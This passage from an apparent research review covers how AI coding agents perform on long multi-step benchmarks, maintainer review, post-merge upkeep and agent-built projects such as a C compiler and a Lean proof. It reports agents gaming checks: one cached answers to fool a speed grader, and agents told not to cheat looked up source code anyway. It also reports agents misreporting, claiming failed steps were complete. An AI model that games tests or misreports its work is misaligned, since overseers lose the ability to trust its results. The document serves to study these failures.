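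In a further experiment, Peng and colleagues tested more directly how much finding the code matters. They gave three agents the proposal, a list of the files in the human solution, and a description of its interfaces, meaning the functions it provides and how other code calls them.

| Agent | Solved with the proposal alone | Solved with files and interfaces |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | 14% | 34% |
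| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 3% | 25% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash in OpenCode | 1% | 17% |

With the extra information, DeepSeek V4 Flash solved about as many tasks at 90 cents each as Opus 5, a far better model, solved without it at $15 each. Deng and colleagues found a similar effect on SWE-Bench Pro, where GPT-5 solved three times as many tasks once people had written down the missing details. The result also supports Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that the work of deciding remains when execution becomes easy. However, Peng and colleagues took the list from a finished solution, and a software architect planning the change in advance would get some of it wrong.

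Even with that help, the best agent failed two tasks in three, so writing the code was also a big obstacle. Agents failed partly because they broke code that already worked. Opus 5's solutions in Claude Code passed only 73 per cent of the tests of existing behaviour, all of which had passed before it started. The failures probably overstate the damage, because a change that stops the whole program from building can fail every test at once.

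Nobody seems to have published a LoLBench result for a newer model. The closest evidence comes from SWE-CoWork, a November 2026 benchmark that divides each assignment's requirements among 26 simulated colleagues, who sometimes contradict each other. *Top AI Coding Agents Pass the Tests but Finish Fewer Than 8%* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the leaders, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, passed about 63 per cent of the tests of new behaviour but completed fewer than 8 per cent of the assignments.

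### Building on the agent's own code

Most benchmarks give the agent a clean start on every task. *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) instead uses 69 tasks, each a chain of 5 to 15 requests on one codebase, and every request after the first starts from the code the agent left behind. Each request has a limit of two to four hours, and the median task allows 16 hours in total.

There are four kinds of task. In the first, the agent speeds up a real library one group of functions at a time without changing its output. In the second, it adds the features of a project's successive releases. In the third, it moves an old application to newer versions of the tools it depends on. In the fourth, it implements successive versions of a standard. For example, one task is to write an interpreter for the Lua programming language and update it from Lua 5.1 to 5.5. Version 5.3 added a separate integer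 type, which changes the results of some arithmetic, so the agent has to revise that behaviour and keep the rest as it was.

Zeng and colleagues grade each step against something that existed before the benchmark, such as a language's official test suite or recordings of how the original application behaved. They also looked for ways to cheat their own graders. One submission stored the answers to repeated inputs and appeared to make an encryption function 194 times as fast, while the reference solution made it 38 times as fast. The graders now change the inputs for each timed run.

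A run counts as solving a task only if every step earns full credit. Each model had four runs per task:

| Model | Runs that solved the whole task | Tasks solved in at least one of four runs | Steps passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 18.5% | 31.9% | 56.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.8% | 24.6% | 49.1% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 10.1% | 27.5% | 40.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 10.1% | 21.7% | 37.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 6.9% | 15.9% | 36.7% |
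| Grok 4.7 | 1.4% | 2.9% | 13.9% |

The interval around the top score runs from 11.6 to 25.7 per cent, so the order of the leading models is uncertain. Thirty-eight of the 69 tasks were not solved by any model. The hardest were those that follow a standard through its versions, where 16 of 20 went unsolved.

The grading is very strict, and for the speed tasks it makes the agents look worse than they are. A step in these tasks passes only if the agent's code is faster than the reference solution. Of the steps that failed, 88 per cent gave correct output but weren't fast enough. Across all nine models, correct solutions made the functions a median of 3.7 times as fast as the code the agent started with.

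The Ethereum task shows where agents fail. Ethereum is a blockchain whose rules change with each major upgrade. The agent has to write a C program that computes the effect of transactions under the original rules, then extend it through 13 upgrades, with two hours for each step and no internet access. The grader replays about 1,000 to 3,800 test cases per step, including altered versions of the public ones, so that an agent can't pass by remembering the answers.

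Nine models made four runs each, and only 15 of the 36 runs passed the first step, which requires most of the program. The number passing stayed between 13 and 16 over the next six upgrades, so nearly all the losses up to that point came at the start. It fell to between 10 and 12 over the following four upgrades, and then to 6, 3 and 6 on the last three, which add new transaction types and new cryptography. Three runs, two by Claude Opus 5.5 and one by GPT-6.1 Sol, passed all 14 steps, taking about seven hours each. At least three others passed the last step after failing the one before it, so agents can repair earlier work, although the task still counts as failed.

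### The arithmetic of chained steps

As with the 40-hour job cut into ten pieces, an agent that passes each independent step with probability p passes all n steps with probability p^n. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 56.8 per cent of its steps, and the median task has eight, so its chance of passing them all would be 0.568^8, or about 1 per cent. Its actual score on whole tasks was 18.5 per cent, so passes and failures must come in clusters.

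Zeng and colleagues found that, across all nine models, a step passed 70.2 per cent of the time when the previous step had passed and 14.1 per cent of the time when it had failed. One possible reason is that mistakes carry forward, since an agent that starts from broken code will often produce more of it. Another is that some tasks suit the models better, in which case passes would cluster even if every step started from perfect code.

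About 40 per cent of runs pass near the start. If only the result of the previous step mattered, with a 70.2 per cent chance of passing each of the seven remaining steps, about 3 per cent of runs would pass all eight. The actual average across the nine models was about 9 per cent, so something that lasts longer than one step, such as differences between tasks or between models, must also play a part. To measure how much damage the agent's own mistakes do, researchers would have to start each step from a correct solution to the previous ones, which Zeng and colleagues list as future work.

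If carried-over mistakes cause most failures, someone managing agents could raise the success rate sharply with modest effort by checking and correcting each step. If the tasks are just too hard, checking would mainly reveal sooner that the agent is failing.

The formula also gives the per-step reliability that unsupervised work requires. For an even chance of passing eight independent steps, an agent needs a success rate of about 92 per cent on each one. For 15 steps, it needs about 95.5 per cent. Clustering lowers these thresholds somewhat, but Opus 5.5 is still far below them on these tasks.

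### How long runs go wrong

Agents on Multi-step SWE rarely ran out of time. Only 12 per cent of failed steps came within five minutes of the limit. For six of the nine models, the median failed step used about a quarter to a third of the time allowed and left more than an hour unused. Runs that passed a step lasted about as long as runs that failed it.

The reports agents wrote at the end of a step explain why they stopped. Zeng and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 sort 2,157 of these reports, without telling it which model had written each one or whether the step had passed. In 52 per cent of failed steps, the agent reported that the work was complete and mentioned no problem. In another 26 per cent, it named a failing check or a missing feature and stopped anyway, with a median of 66 minutes left. It cited the time limit in only 3 per cent, and the rest ended without a report.

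An agent's report that a step is complete is therefore weak evidence that the step succeeded. Across the nine models, 57 per cent of the steps reported as complete had failed, compared with 65 per cent of all steps. Reports from the strongest models are more useful. Claude Opus 5.5 reported gaps in 68 per cent of its failures, and 26 per cent of the steps it reported as complete had failed, compared with 43 per cent of all its steps. A manager would still have to check its work.

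Many agents had tested their work, but their tests contained the same mistakes as their programs. One task is to build a program that works out the layout of web pages. In one run, Claude Fable 5.1 passed every public test but still got the size of "floats" (boxes that text flows around) wrong. The public tests had two cases for floats and the hidden ones had 22. In a run on a mail server, Qwen 3.8 Max wrote a test with a command's arguments in the wrong order. It then changed its program to match the test, although the specification it had been given showed the correct order.

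Runs that passed the same steps tended to check their work against something the agent had not written. In a task to implement TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic, a successful Claude Opus 5.5 run found an existing test suite among the packages on its machine, built it, and fixed the bugs that the tests exposed. In a task to modernise an old application, two runs upgraded a component called Guice although nobody had asked them to, and the upgrade changed how the application handled two web requests. The run that compared the result with the original application noticed the difference and undid the upgrade. The other, by GPT-6 Astra, kept the upgrade and failed.

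Some agents found evidence of a fault but dismissed it. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash got "not a number" from a program where the documentation specified zero. It accepted the result because the code it had inherited gave the same one, and stopped with more than three hours left. Claude Fable 5.1 ran a checking tool that flagged 11 functions, and judged them all acceptable. Zhao and colleagues found a similar weakness in models from 2025, which often failed even though they already had the information they needed. The weakness has lasted through more than a year of rapid progress, although it may be less common now.

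Pushing agents to continue helps somewhat. *LoopsBench* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested models from earlier in the year on 112 long tasks drawn from university programming projects, sequences of pull requests and series of research papers. Each task consists of smaller units, some of which depend on others. Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code solved 17 per cent of the tasks when it worked until it stopped by itself, and 25 per cent when an outer program sent it back to unfinished work. No other combination of model and agent program did better, even though agents could read the tests. GPT-5.5 in Codex rose from 14 to 21 per cent in the same way.

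Li and colleagues also found that agents' plans left out many of the dependencies between units, and that Claude Code later broke about 7 per cent of the requirements it had already met. Some of the omissions could reflect a different but workable plan. The broken requirements are harder to excuse, although the agents did not see results from the official checks as they worked, which a programmer on a real project normally would. These benchmarks test only what the code does, so they do not show whether it also becomes harder to change after many rounds.

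### Products built request by request

Agents do much better at building familiar kinds of web applications. Replit, whose customers build software by describing it to an agent, uses its own benchmark to choose which models to offer. *ViBench 2.0* (Catasta, 2026) describes 17 web products, modelled on widely used software, that grow through 241 feature requests. Another agent then tests each finished product in a browser, following 544 test plans, and a product passes only if every plan passes.

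The three strongest of nine models passed up to 98 per cent of the plans and delivered a fully working product in at most 65 per cent of attempts. Those rates are more than three times the best on Multi-step SWE, probably partly because models have been trained on many similar applications. The grading is also more lenient, because Catasta judges only the finished product, so an agent can fix an early mistake before grading.

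This benchmark also provides the best evidence that strict scores can change quickly. Across three releases of one model family, the share of products that worked fully on the first attempt rose from 3 to 53 per cent, and the cost of each build more than halved. Each product has 32 test plans on average. If the plans were independent, a model that passed 90 per cent of them would deliver a working product about 3 per cent of the time, and one that passed 98 per cent would do so about 52 per cent of the time. A modest gain in reliability can therefore greatly raise an all-or-nothing score. Multi-step SWE scores could rise in the same way, although Opus 5.5 would first have to pass far more than 57 per cent of its steps.

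## Whether code that passes tests is fit to merge and maintain

The agent's fix for pylint passed its hidden tests, but a careful reviewer might have sent it back. In a study METR published in March 2026, maintainers of three SWE-bench projects reviewed patches (sets of code changes) that agents had written for SWE-bench Verified. METR concluded that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests.

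### Four maintainers and 296 patches

METR recruited the maintainers by cold email, two from scikit-learn, one from the documentation tool Sphinx and one from the testing tool pytest. They reviewed 296 patches, 265 of which had passed the hidden tests. The patches came from five models (an early version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5) and covered 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. These tasks were small, and the human fix changed about 17 lines on average.

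The maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub, much as they normally do, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. They either accepted a patch or gave a main reason for requesting changes: it didn't solve the problem, it broke other code, or its code was poor, for instance because it was long-winded or ignored the project's conventions. METR made things a little easier for the models by removing stray debugging files and telling the maintainers not to insist on new tests, which projects normally expect.

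Reviewers also sometimes reject good work, because they misjudge it or their tastes differ. To measure this, METR mixed in 47 of the human patches that the projects had merged. The maintainers accepted 68 per cent of them, so METR divides each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. If maintainers accept 34 per cent of a model's patches, its adjusted score is 50. A score of 100 would mean that maintainers accepted the model's patches as often as the human ones.

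On average, the models' scores on the hidden tests were 24.2 percentage points higher than their adjusted acceptance rates and 34.9 points higher than their unadjusted rates. The models passed the tests on 265 of 475 attempts, or 56 per cent, so the unadjusted gap means that maintainers accepted about 21 per cent of all attempts, or nearly four in ten of the patches that passed. With the adjustment, they accepted nearly six in ten of those patches, so "roughly half" slightly overstates the share refused.

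The baseline is uncertain because it comes from only 47 human patches. The true acceptance rate for human patches could plausibly be anywhere from 55 to 81 per cent, which would put the adjusted gap between about 18 and 30 points. The maintainers may also have recognised some of the human patches, which would raise the baseline and make the models look worse.

The adjustment also can't remove the advantage the human patches had as finished versions, usually written with the help of reviewers' comments. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, so METR does not claim that the models were incapable of meeting the maintainers' standards. It thinks better prompting could fix many of the faults. The study also covers only one benchmark and one harness.

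Maintainers' reasons for rejecting patches varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more patches that passed without solving the problem. Claude Opus 4's patches were accepted only slightly more often, but many of its failures were now due to poor code rather than failed tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly improved code quality, and GPT-5 wrote noticeably worse code than the Anthropic models. Simon Ritter, of the Java company Azul, told LeadDev's *AI-generated code passes far more automated tests than human* (2026) that good and bad style are a matter of the maintainer's opinion. He has a point, but the same maintainers also judged the human patches, so the adjustment already allows for much of this.

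The finding on progress is weaker. Adjusted acceptance rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test scores, but the standard error was 5.5 points, and the result depends on which models are included. With only the models that led the field when they came out, the difference shrinks to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, and for scikit-learn alone it reverses. The Entropic Thoughts post *Are LLMs not getting better?* looked at acceptance rates alone and questioned whether they had improved at all. One commenter replied in the discussion of the post that the sample ends with Claude Sonnet 4.5, just before a jump in quality that most users noticed with Opus 4.5 and 4.6.

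### Newer models and maintainers' own rules

The closest thing to a repeat with newer models is FrontierCode, a benchmark from Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) report in *Introducing FrontierCode* that more than 20 maintainers of 36 open-source projects wrote the tasks and grading rules, spending over 40 hours on each task. Some rules are blockers, meaning that a maintainer would refuse any patch that broke one, and such a patch scores zero. The other rules earn points for qualities such as readability. A patch that breaks no blockers scores the weighted share of rules it meets.

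Besides running hidden tests, the grader runs the agent's own tests on the original, faulty code, where they must fail, because a test that passes there can't detect the fault. Other rules limit which files a patch may touch and how much it may add. A language model grades style against the maintainer's written description.

One task shows how a patch can work correctly and still be unfit to merge. A C++ tool called jsonschema printed warnings from many places in its code, and the agent had to route them all through a new function, LOG_WARNING. For warnings that run over several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line and sent the rest straight to the error output. Users see the same text either way. But if someone later changes LOG_WARNING to write to a file, only the first line of those warnings will go there, so the maintainer made this a blocker.

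In October 2026, Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) reported scores of 45.5 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5 and 42.8 for GPT-6 Astra. Because a patch that breaks a blocker scores zero and no patch can score above 100, at least 45.5 per cent of Opus 5.5's patches broke no blocker. On version 1.1, whose tasks are smaller, the same two models scored 54.6 and 53.3. Opus 4.8 scored 34.3 on the main set of the first version in June. The later scores suggest rapid progress, though they aren't directly comparable because Cognition revised the benchmark after June. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, that revision gives zero to runs that looked up the solution online.

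These scores are not acceptance rates, and people would probably not score 100, since METR's maintainers rejected about a third of the human patches they saw. Still, on a large share of the tasks, the best models fail at least one blocking requirement or lose many points for quality.

### How an agent's code changes as it grows

A patch that looks acceptable today can make the next change harder. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tests this by making agents extend their own programs. Each of its 36 problems has three to eight successive requests, 196 in all. The agent writes a program from scratch for the first request. For each later request, it gets the new specification and its existing code, but no record of its earlier sessions. Multi-step SWE also makes agents build on their own code, but it grades only what the program does, while *SlopCodeBench* also measures how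 the code is written.

The specifications describe only what the program must do, so the agent must choose the internal structure. In one problem, the agent builds a tool that searches source code. The first request covers Python files, the second adds JavaScript and C++, and the fifth adds Go, Rust and Java. An agent that writes Python rules into every part of the first version has to rewrite much of it twice.

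Orlanski and colleagues use two measures of decline. Verbosity is the share of lines that duplicate other code in the program or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code. Erosion is the share of the program's complexity that sits in functions that are already complicated. They start from cyclomatic complexity, or CC, which counts the independent paths through a function and goes up by about one with every "if" or loop. Each function then has a mass:

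mass = CC × √(lines of code)

Erosion is the mass of all functions with a CC above 10, divided by the mass of all functions. Suppose a program has five simple functions, each with a CC of 4 and 16 lines, and one big function with a CC of 20 and 100 lines. The simple functions have a mass of 16 each, or 80 together, and the big one has a mass of 200, so erosion is 200/280, or 0.71. Splitting the big function into simple ones would reduce erosion to zero without changing what the program does.

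None of the 15 models completed any problem. GPT-5.5 did best, passing every test, including those from earlier requests, on 14.8 per cent of requests. Erosion rose in 77 per cent of runs and verbosity in 75.5 per cent. The main function in one of Claude Opus 4.7's programs grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight requests, with the same pair of branches repeated for each of seven command-line options.

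For comparison, Orlanski and colleagues measured 473 open-source Python projects. They also tried telling agents which bad habits to avoid:

| Code | Verbosity | Erosion |
|---|---|---|
| Open-source projects | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| All agents | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, told only to solve the problem | 0.48 | 0.76 |
| GPT-5.5, told only to solve the problem | 0.32 | 0.49 |
| GPT-5.5, told which habits to avoid | 0.21 | 0.21 |

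The verbosity comparison is somewhat unfair to the agents, because the 137 patterns come partly from habits seen in agents' code, and people may waste lines in ways the patterns miss. The erosion comparison doesn't have this problem. Erosion also grew about five times as fast per step in agents' code as in human projects, but the steps aren't equivalent, because an agent's step is a whole new feature, while two sampled versions of a human project could be a small fix apart or months apart.

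Giving GPT-5.5 a list of bad habits to avoid brought its erosion below the average for human projects, but the share of requests on which it passed every test fell from 14.8 to 9.2 per cent, or from 29 requests to 18. Code still got worse with each request at about the same rate as without the list, except for GPT-5.4's, which ended better than it started. Asking agents to write a plan first had the same two effects, making the code cleaner and lowering the share of requests on which they passed every test.

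### After the merge

Open-source projects merge agents' work more often than METR's study might suggest. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026) found that projects merged 76.8 per cent of 31,268 agent pull requests, compared with 82.8 per cent of 6,135 human ones. On a real project, a person chooses which tasks to give the agent and can ask for changes, and often nobody reviews the code closely. One study cited by Takerngsaksiri and colleagues, whose work is discussed below, found no recorded human review for 61.4 per cent of agent pull requests.

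Three studies follow the code after merging. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) looked for later pull requests that fixed a fault the merged one had introduced. A language model judged each candidate, and people checked samples of its judgments. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) counted reverts, which undo an earlier change, and searched the new code for patterns that often signal a security flaw, such as a password written into the code. *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026) traced individual lines of code through 182 projects to find which later change replaced them and why.

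| Measure | Agents | People | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merged changes that needed a fix within 30 days | 3.7% | 2.3% | Takerngsaksiri and colleagues |
| Merged changes followed by a revert within 90 days | 6.1% (Codex) to 14.5% (Devin) | 11.5% | Kraishan |
| Changes with a suspicious security pattern | 2.9% | 4.6% | Kraishan |
| Lines that a bug fix changed within 180 days | 4.0% | 2.7% | Xia and Miller |

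Xia and Miller have the most recent data, up to May 2026, and compare agents with people in the same projects on the same kinds of files. Agents' lines were no more likely than people's to be replaced overall, but bug fixes and other corrections replaced them at a 49 per cent higher rate, with a wide confidence interval of 5 to 112 per cent. The absolute difference in bug fixes is about 13 lines per thousand. Some of the "human" code probably came from AI tools that left no trace, so the true difference may be larger.

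Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found a similar result for older agents, using data that ends in July 2025. Within the same projects, the odds that a merged change needed a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents as for people.

Kraishan, using data from the same period, finds much less cause for concern. Projects reverted Codex's changes about half as often as people's and Devin's somewhat more often, while the rates for the other three agents were not clearly different from people's. But a good part of the Codex work came from projects with no human changes in the comparison, and those projects may revert less. Kraishan also counts any revert that touched the file a change had altered most, so some of the counted reverts may have undone other changes. Codex had the lowest revert rate in this study and the highest rate of follow-up fixes in the other, which suggests that the two studies measure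 different things. Kraishan is still right that one agent's results are a poor guide to another's.

The evidence on security is also mixed. Xia and Miller ran a scanner with a much larger set of rules and found 14 per cent more warnings per line in agents' code, and a 51 per cent higher rate of serious warnings. In both studies, a scanner's warning does not prove that the code has a flaw.

A merge is weak evidence that a change works as described. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined 30 merged fixes that agents wrote to make software faster. Nine brought no significant gain or made the program slower, and in most cases the tests that came with the fix also passed on the old code. *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* (2026) found that projects merged 73.5 per cent of agents' attempts to reorganise Python code, and that many of the merged changes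 introduced new pylint warnings, often while removing others.

Review seems to help. Xia and Miller found that agents' code needed about 6 per cent more upkeep relative to people's for every additional ten percentage points of pull requests that a project merged without review. Together, the project characteristics they tested explained only 6 per cent of the differences between projects, so other factors matter much more.

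Reviewers are already more suspicious of agents' work than of people's. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) asked reviewers whether they would accept, without asking for an explanation, a change that had passed its tests. They were less willing when an AI had written it, for every type of change. The difference was largest for refactoring, where 146 respondents rated the AI's change lower and 21 rated it higher. This agrees with the longer reviews that Chen and Stratton found inside firms.

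### Better instructions or a lasting gap

Agents may write poor code because nobody tells them what good code looks like or returns poor code for revision. GPT-5.5's erosion fell by more than half when it had a list of habits to avoid. Training may matter as much as instruction. When models were told only to solve the problem, erosion fell from 0.73 with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Codex to 0.49 with GPT-5.5, but rose from 0.70 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 0.76 with Opus 4.7. These opposite trends suggest that poor structure is not a fixed limit of language models.

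The other explanation is that tests can't capture what maintainers want, so the gap will last. No test of what users see could distinguish Opus 4.8's warnings from the version the maintainer wanted, so training that rewards passing tests doesn't favor either. A maintainer can write the preference down as a rule, but doing that thoroughly for FrontierCode took more than 40 hours per task, and no employer will spend that long on every change. Naur would have added that maintainers couldn't write down everything they know, however long they had.

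The first explanation fits the evidence better for style and conventions, which a maintainer can state once and reuse. FrontierCode also gives developers a way to measure the rest, so they can train for it. The second explanation is stronger for structure, because nobody can list in advance which parts of a program will have to change, and agents' code kept getting worse even when they had instructions to keep it clean or plan ahead.

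Third, maintainers' standards may shift substantially as agents write and review more code, as METR notes. Projects may then accept code that they now refuse only because it is tedious for a person to read. In the *Who Finishes the Job?* data, the agent that made a faulty change also submitted the fix in 69.6 per cent of cases, though a person may have asked for it. One commenter on *Are LLMs not getting better?* already merges everything an agent writes for a one-person project and deals with problems later, accepting worse code in return for speed.

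Some standards, however, make later changes safer, whether a person or an agent makes them. An agent that edits LOG_WARNING has to know that other lines bypass it, and an agent that fixes a bug in duplicated code has to find every copy. From the first request to the last in SlopCodeBench, the average cost per request more than doubled, and the share of requests on which agents got even the core features right fell from 65 to 36 per cent. Some of this would have happened even if the code had stayed clean, because the programs grew and the requests got harder.

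In the projects Xia and Miller studied, people still made more than half of the bug fixes to lines written by agents. When agents' share of the code rose by ten percentage points, the odds that a person's next commit was a correction rose by about 9 per cent. If those projects lowered their standards now, their human maintainers would have to do some of the extra repairs.

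## Programs built almost entirely by agents

In 2026, teams of agents wrote a 100,000-line C compiler and a 13-million-line mathematical proof, and the people in charge wrote almost none of either. On benchmarks, the best agents complete fewer than one in five long chains of changes. The two projects went better partly because both teams could test their work at any moment against an independent check, meaning a source of truth that the agents did not write, such as an existing compiler or a program that verifies proofs.

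### A C compiler for $20,000

In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, describes an experiment from early 2026 in which 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler for C. The goal was for it to compile the kernel of the Linux operating system. The work took two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, and cost just under $20,000. The compiler can build Linux for three kinds of processor, along with large programs such as the database SQLite, and it passes 99 per cent of the tests in most compiler test suites.

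By Welsh's figures, an engineer would take 1,000 days to write 100,000 lines and cost $1.2 million, sixty times what the agents cost. But Welsh assumed ten tokens per line, and the agents produced about 1,400 per line, so almost none of what they wrote ended up in the finished program. The agents' cost also leaves out Carlini's time.

Each agent worked on its own copy of the code. It claimed a task by adding a text file to a shared folder, so that the others would choose something else. When it finished, it merged its work and began again in a fresh session. No agent directed the others. Carlini set the goal and some of the design, such as the kind of intermediate code the compiler should use, but he spent most of his effort on the tests. He found good compiler test suites, wrote scripts that built open-source programs, and added new tests when he saw the agents making a new kind of mistake.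 Near the end, the agents often broke old features when they added new ones, so he set up tests that ran automatically on every change.

While hundreds of separate tests were failing, each of the sixteen agents could work on a different one. They got stuck on the Linux kernel because it gave them only one test, whether the kernel ran. Every agent hit the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote the others' fixes. Carlini's solution was a script that compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC, a long-established C compiler, and a random few with the agents' compiler. If the kernel ran, those few files were fine. If it didn't, the script switched some of them back to GCC to narrow down the fault. This let each agent work on a different bug in different files.

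The compiler still has serious gaps. It calls GCC for one stage of starting Linux on ordinary PC processors, because its own code for that stage came to more than 60 kilobytes and Linux allows 32. Its programs run more slowly than those GCC produces with all optimisations turned off. Carlini tried hard to fix several of these faults and mostly failed, because new features and fixes kept breaking what already worked. He thought the project had nearly reached the limits of what that model could do.

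Chris Lattner, who created the widely used compiler framework LLVM, read the compiler's code and its history. Lattner (2026), *The Claude C Compiler*, calls it a competent textbook implementation, like one a strong team of undergraduates might build early in a project. The first large commit laid down a sound architecture almost in one go. He also found design choices that seemed aimed at passing the tests rather than handling C in general. He concluded that the compiler would not work well far beyond its test suite, and its list of reported bugs appeared to confirm this.

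Lattner saw nothing new in the design either. He thinks the agents in effect translated large parts of LLVM and GCC into Rust. The agents had no internet access, but both compilers are in the training data of any large model. The project is therefore good evidence that agents can build a big program of a well-known kind, but weaker evidence that they can build one of an unfamiliar kind.

### Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days

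Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995, in 129 pages that other mathematicians took months to check. Lean is a programming language in which a proof is a kind of program, and Lean checks every step. Putting a proof into Lean is slow because people have to spell out steps that a human reader would fill in. In 2024, a community led by Kevin Buzzard at Imperial College London began to do this for Fermat's theorem, expecting it to take years.

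Anthropic reports that in August 2026 dozens of Claude agents finished the job in 11 days, proving about 29,500 intermediate theorems. About 2.5 million of the 13 million lines are software-generated boilerplate. The agents used an internal model roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1 and produced about six billion output tokens. Anthropic does not give the cost. At the compiler project's overall rate of $143 per million output tokens, it would be about $860,000, but this is only a rough guess because the two models may differ in price.

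According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, people wrote no mathematics during the run and no Lean beyond the one-line statement of the theorem, though they sometimes suggested priorities or offered encouragement. But the agents relied heavily on earlier work by mathematicians, which gave them a detailed plan for proving a result already known to be true. They followed a published, simplified version of Wiles's argument, adapted 106 files from two earlier projects, and built on Mathlib, the main community library of mathematics in Lean.

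Even so, the first attempts failed. The agents made some early progress, then lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. The successful attempt used Prove2Me, a platform built for this purpose by DAPLab (2026), a research group at Columbia University. Prove2Me stores each theorem separately, with links to the theorems its proof depends on. An agent can pick any unproved theorem, assume the linked theorems are true, and work without knowing what the other agents are doing. Each theorem also has a plain-language description, which helps agents find results they can reuse.

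Lean can reject a bad proof, but it can't stop agents from spending a day trying to prove something false. So before work started on a statement, other agents usually checked whether it was true, and they caught several false ones early. On the third day, one agent pointed out that another had relied on a false claim about a class of functions, and the second agent dropped its approach. The agents were poor at estimating how long work would take. On the morning of the fifth day, they estimated in their shared plan that the rest of a major step would take one to three weeks, but they finished it that evening.

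Lean accepted the final proof, and so did two outside checkers, one of which also confirmed that the theorem matches the version stated in Mathlib. Lean can't check whether a statement means what its author intended, which would be a large gap for most software. Here the only statement that had to be right was one line long, and mathematicians had agreed on it for centuries. A badly chosen intermediate theorem could waste effort but not make the result wrong.

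Buzzard, who reviewed the proof, said it shows that such work is now "robust enough to be built upon". But Mathlib would not accept the code in its current form, so it has the same shortcoming as the patches that METR's maintainers rejected for quality.

Formal proofs don't always cost this much. Anthropic researchers also used three personal Claude subscriptions, through Prove2Me, to formalise in three days Vinogradov's theorem that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes.

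### Rebuilding a program from its behaviour

One compiler and one proof can't show how often such projects succeed, and companies are more likely to publish their successes. Two benchmarks give a better idea of the success rate. The first, *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026), uses 200 open-source programs with their source code removed, from small command-line tools to SQLite and the video converter FFmpeg. The agent gets the documentation and the finished program, which it can run but not read. It has up to six hours to write a new program that behaves the same way, in any language and with any design.

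Another agent wrote the hidden tests by exploring the original program and recording what it did, which produced a median of 770 tests per task. The tests compare only behaviour, so the agent being tested can't fail for choosing different names or a different structure, a problem that spoiled many SWE-bench tasks. It could have found out any behaviour the tests check by running the original. Yang and colleagues compare this to asking a product manager what should happen when a user types a certain command.

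When the benchmark came out on 6 May 2026, none of the nine models tested passed every test on any task. The best, Claude Opus 4.7, passed at least 95 per cent of the tests on 3 per cent of tasks. Six days later, Lieret (2026) announced that GPT-5.5 had become the first model to solve a task. It solved the task twice, in C at one setting and in Python at another.

MirrorCode, a similar benchmark from Epoch AI, uses 25 programs and also requires output that exactly matches the original program's. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that Claude Opus 4.7 had a solve rate of 56 per cent, though the same model had completed nothing on ProgramBench. The two benchmarks differ in their programs and tests, and also in how much effort goes into each attempt. On ProgramBench, Opus 4.7 spent an average of $3.81 per task, and the nine models ended 98 per cent of their runs themselves, treating the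 work as finished. MirrorCode's leaderboard allows ten billion tokens and seven days per attempt. One run on one of the largest programs lasted 19 days with no human help and cost $2,600. Epoch AI estimates that the hardest programs would take an engineer weeks to months.

Agents write these programs with less code, fewer files and longer functions than people do. Among ProgramBench solutions that passed at least 75 per cent of the tests, the median had 1,173 lines in 3 files, compared with 3,068 lines in 15 files for the originals. Four models that Yang and colleagues examined closely wrote between 10 and 29 per cent as many functions as the human programmers, and their functions were longer. The solutions are probably shorter partly because they lack features, since they could fail up to a quarter of the tests, and partly because many agents chose Python, which takes fewer lines than C.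 Missing features and the choice of Python are less likely to explain why the code is concentrated in so few files. That concentration matches the erosion that Orlanski and colleagues measured.

Agents could also have remembered the original code. To test this, Yang and colleagues made them write in a different language from the original. The two strongest Claude models did clearly worse, but all three GPT models did slightly better, so the result is inconclusive. When agents had internet access and were told not to cheat, three of the four models tested still broke the rules on 20 to 36 per cent of tasks, mostly by looking up the source code. These rates are rough because they come from a panel of nine language models that often disagreed.

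### When more agents help

The compiler and the proof both used many agents at once, and products such as Codex and Claude Code now let an agent start its own helpers, called subagents. Lyu, Yin and Zhang (2026), in *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*, compared a single agent with one that could start up to 20 subagents. They drew 30 tasks at random from ProgramBench and 30 from NL2Repo, a benchmark in which the agent builds a Python library from a written specification. Subagents raised the pass rate on hidden tests by about 1 to 5 percentage points and cost 2.6 to 3.8 times as much. At equal cost, the single agent did as well or better.

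A larger study, *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), found that subagents can also lower success rates. It tested three products on 354 tasks, with and without subagents, in 2,124 runs that cost about $20,800 in all. Depending on the product, subagents multiplied token use by 1.41 to 3.31 and changed the overall success rate by between −11.9 and +2.3 points. The table shows the share of tasks solved, first by one agent and then with subagents. RepoZero tasks involve rebuilding Python packages in JavaScript or C code in Rust.

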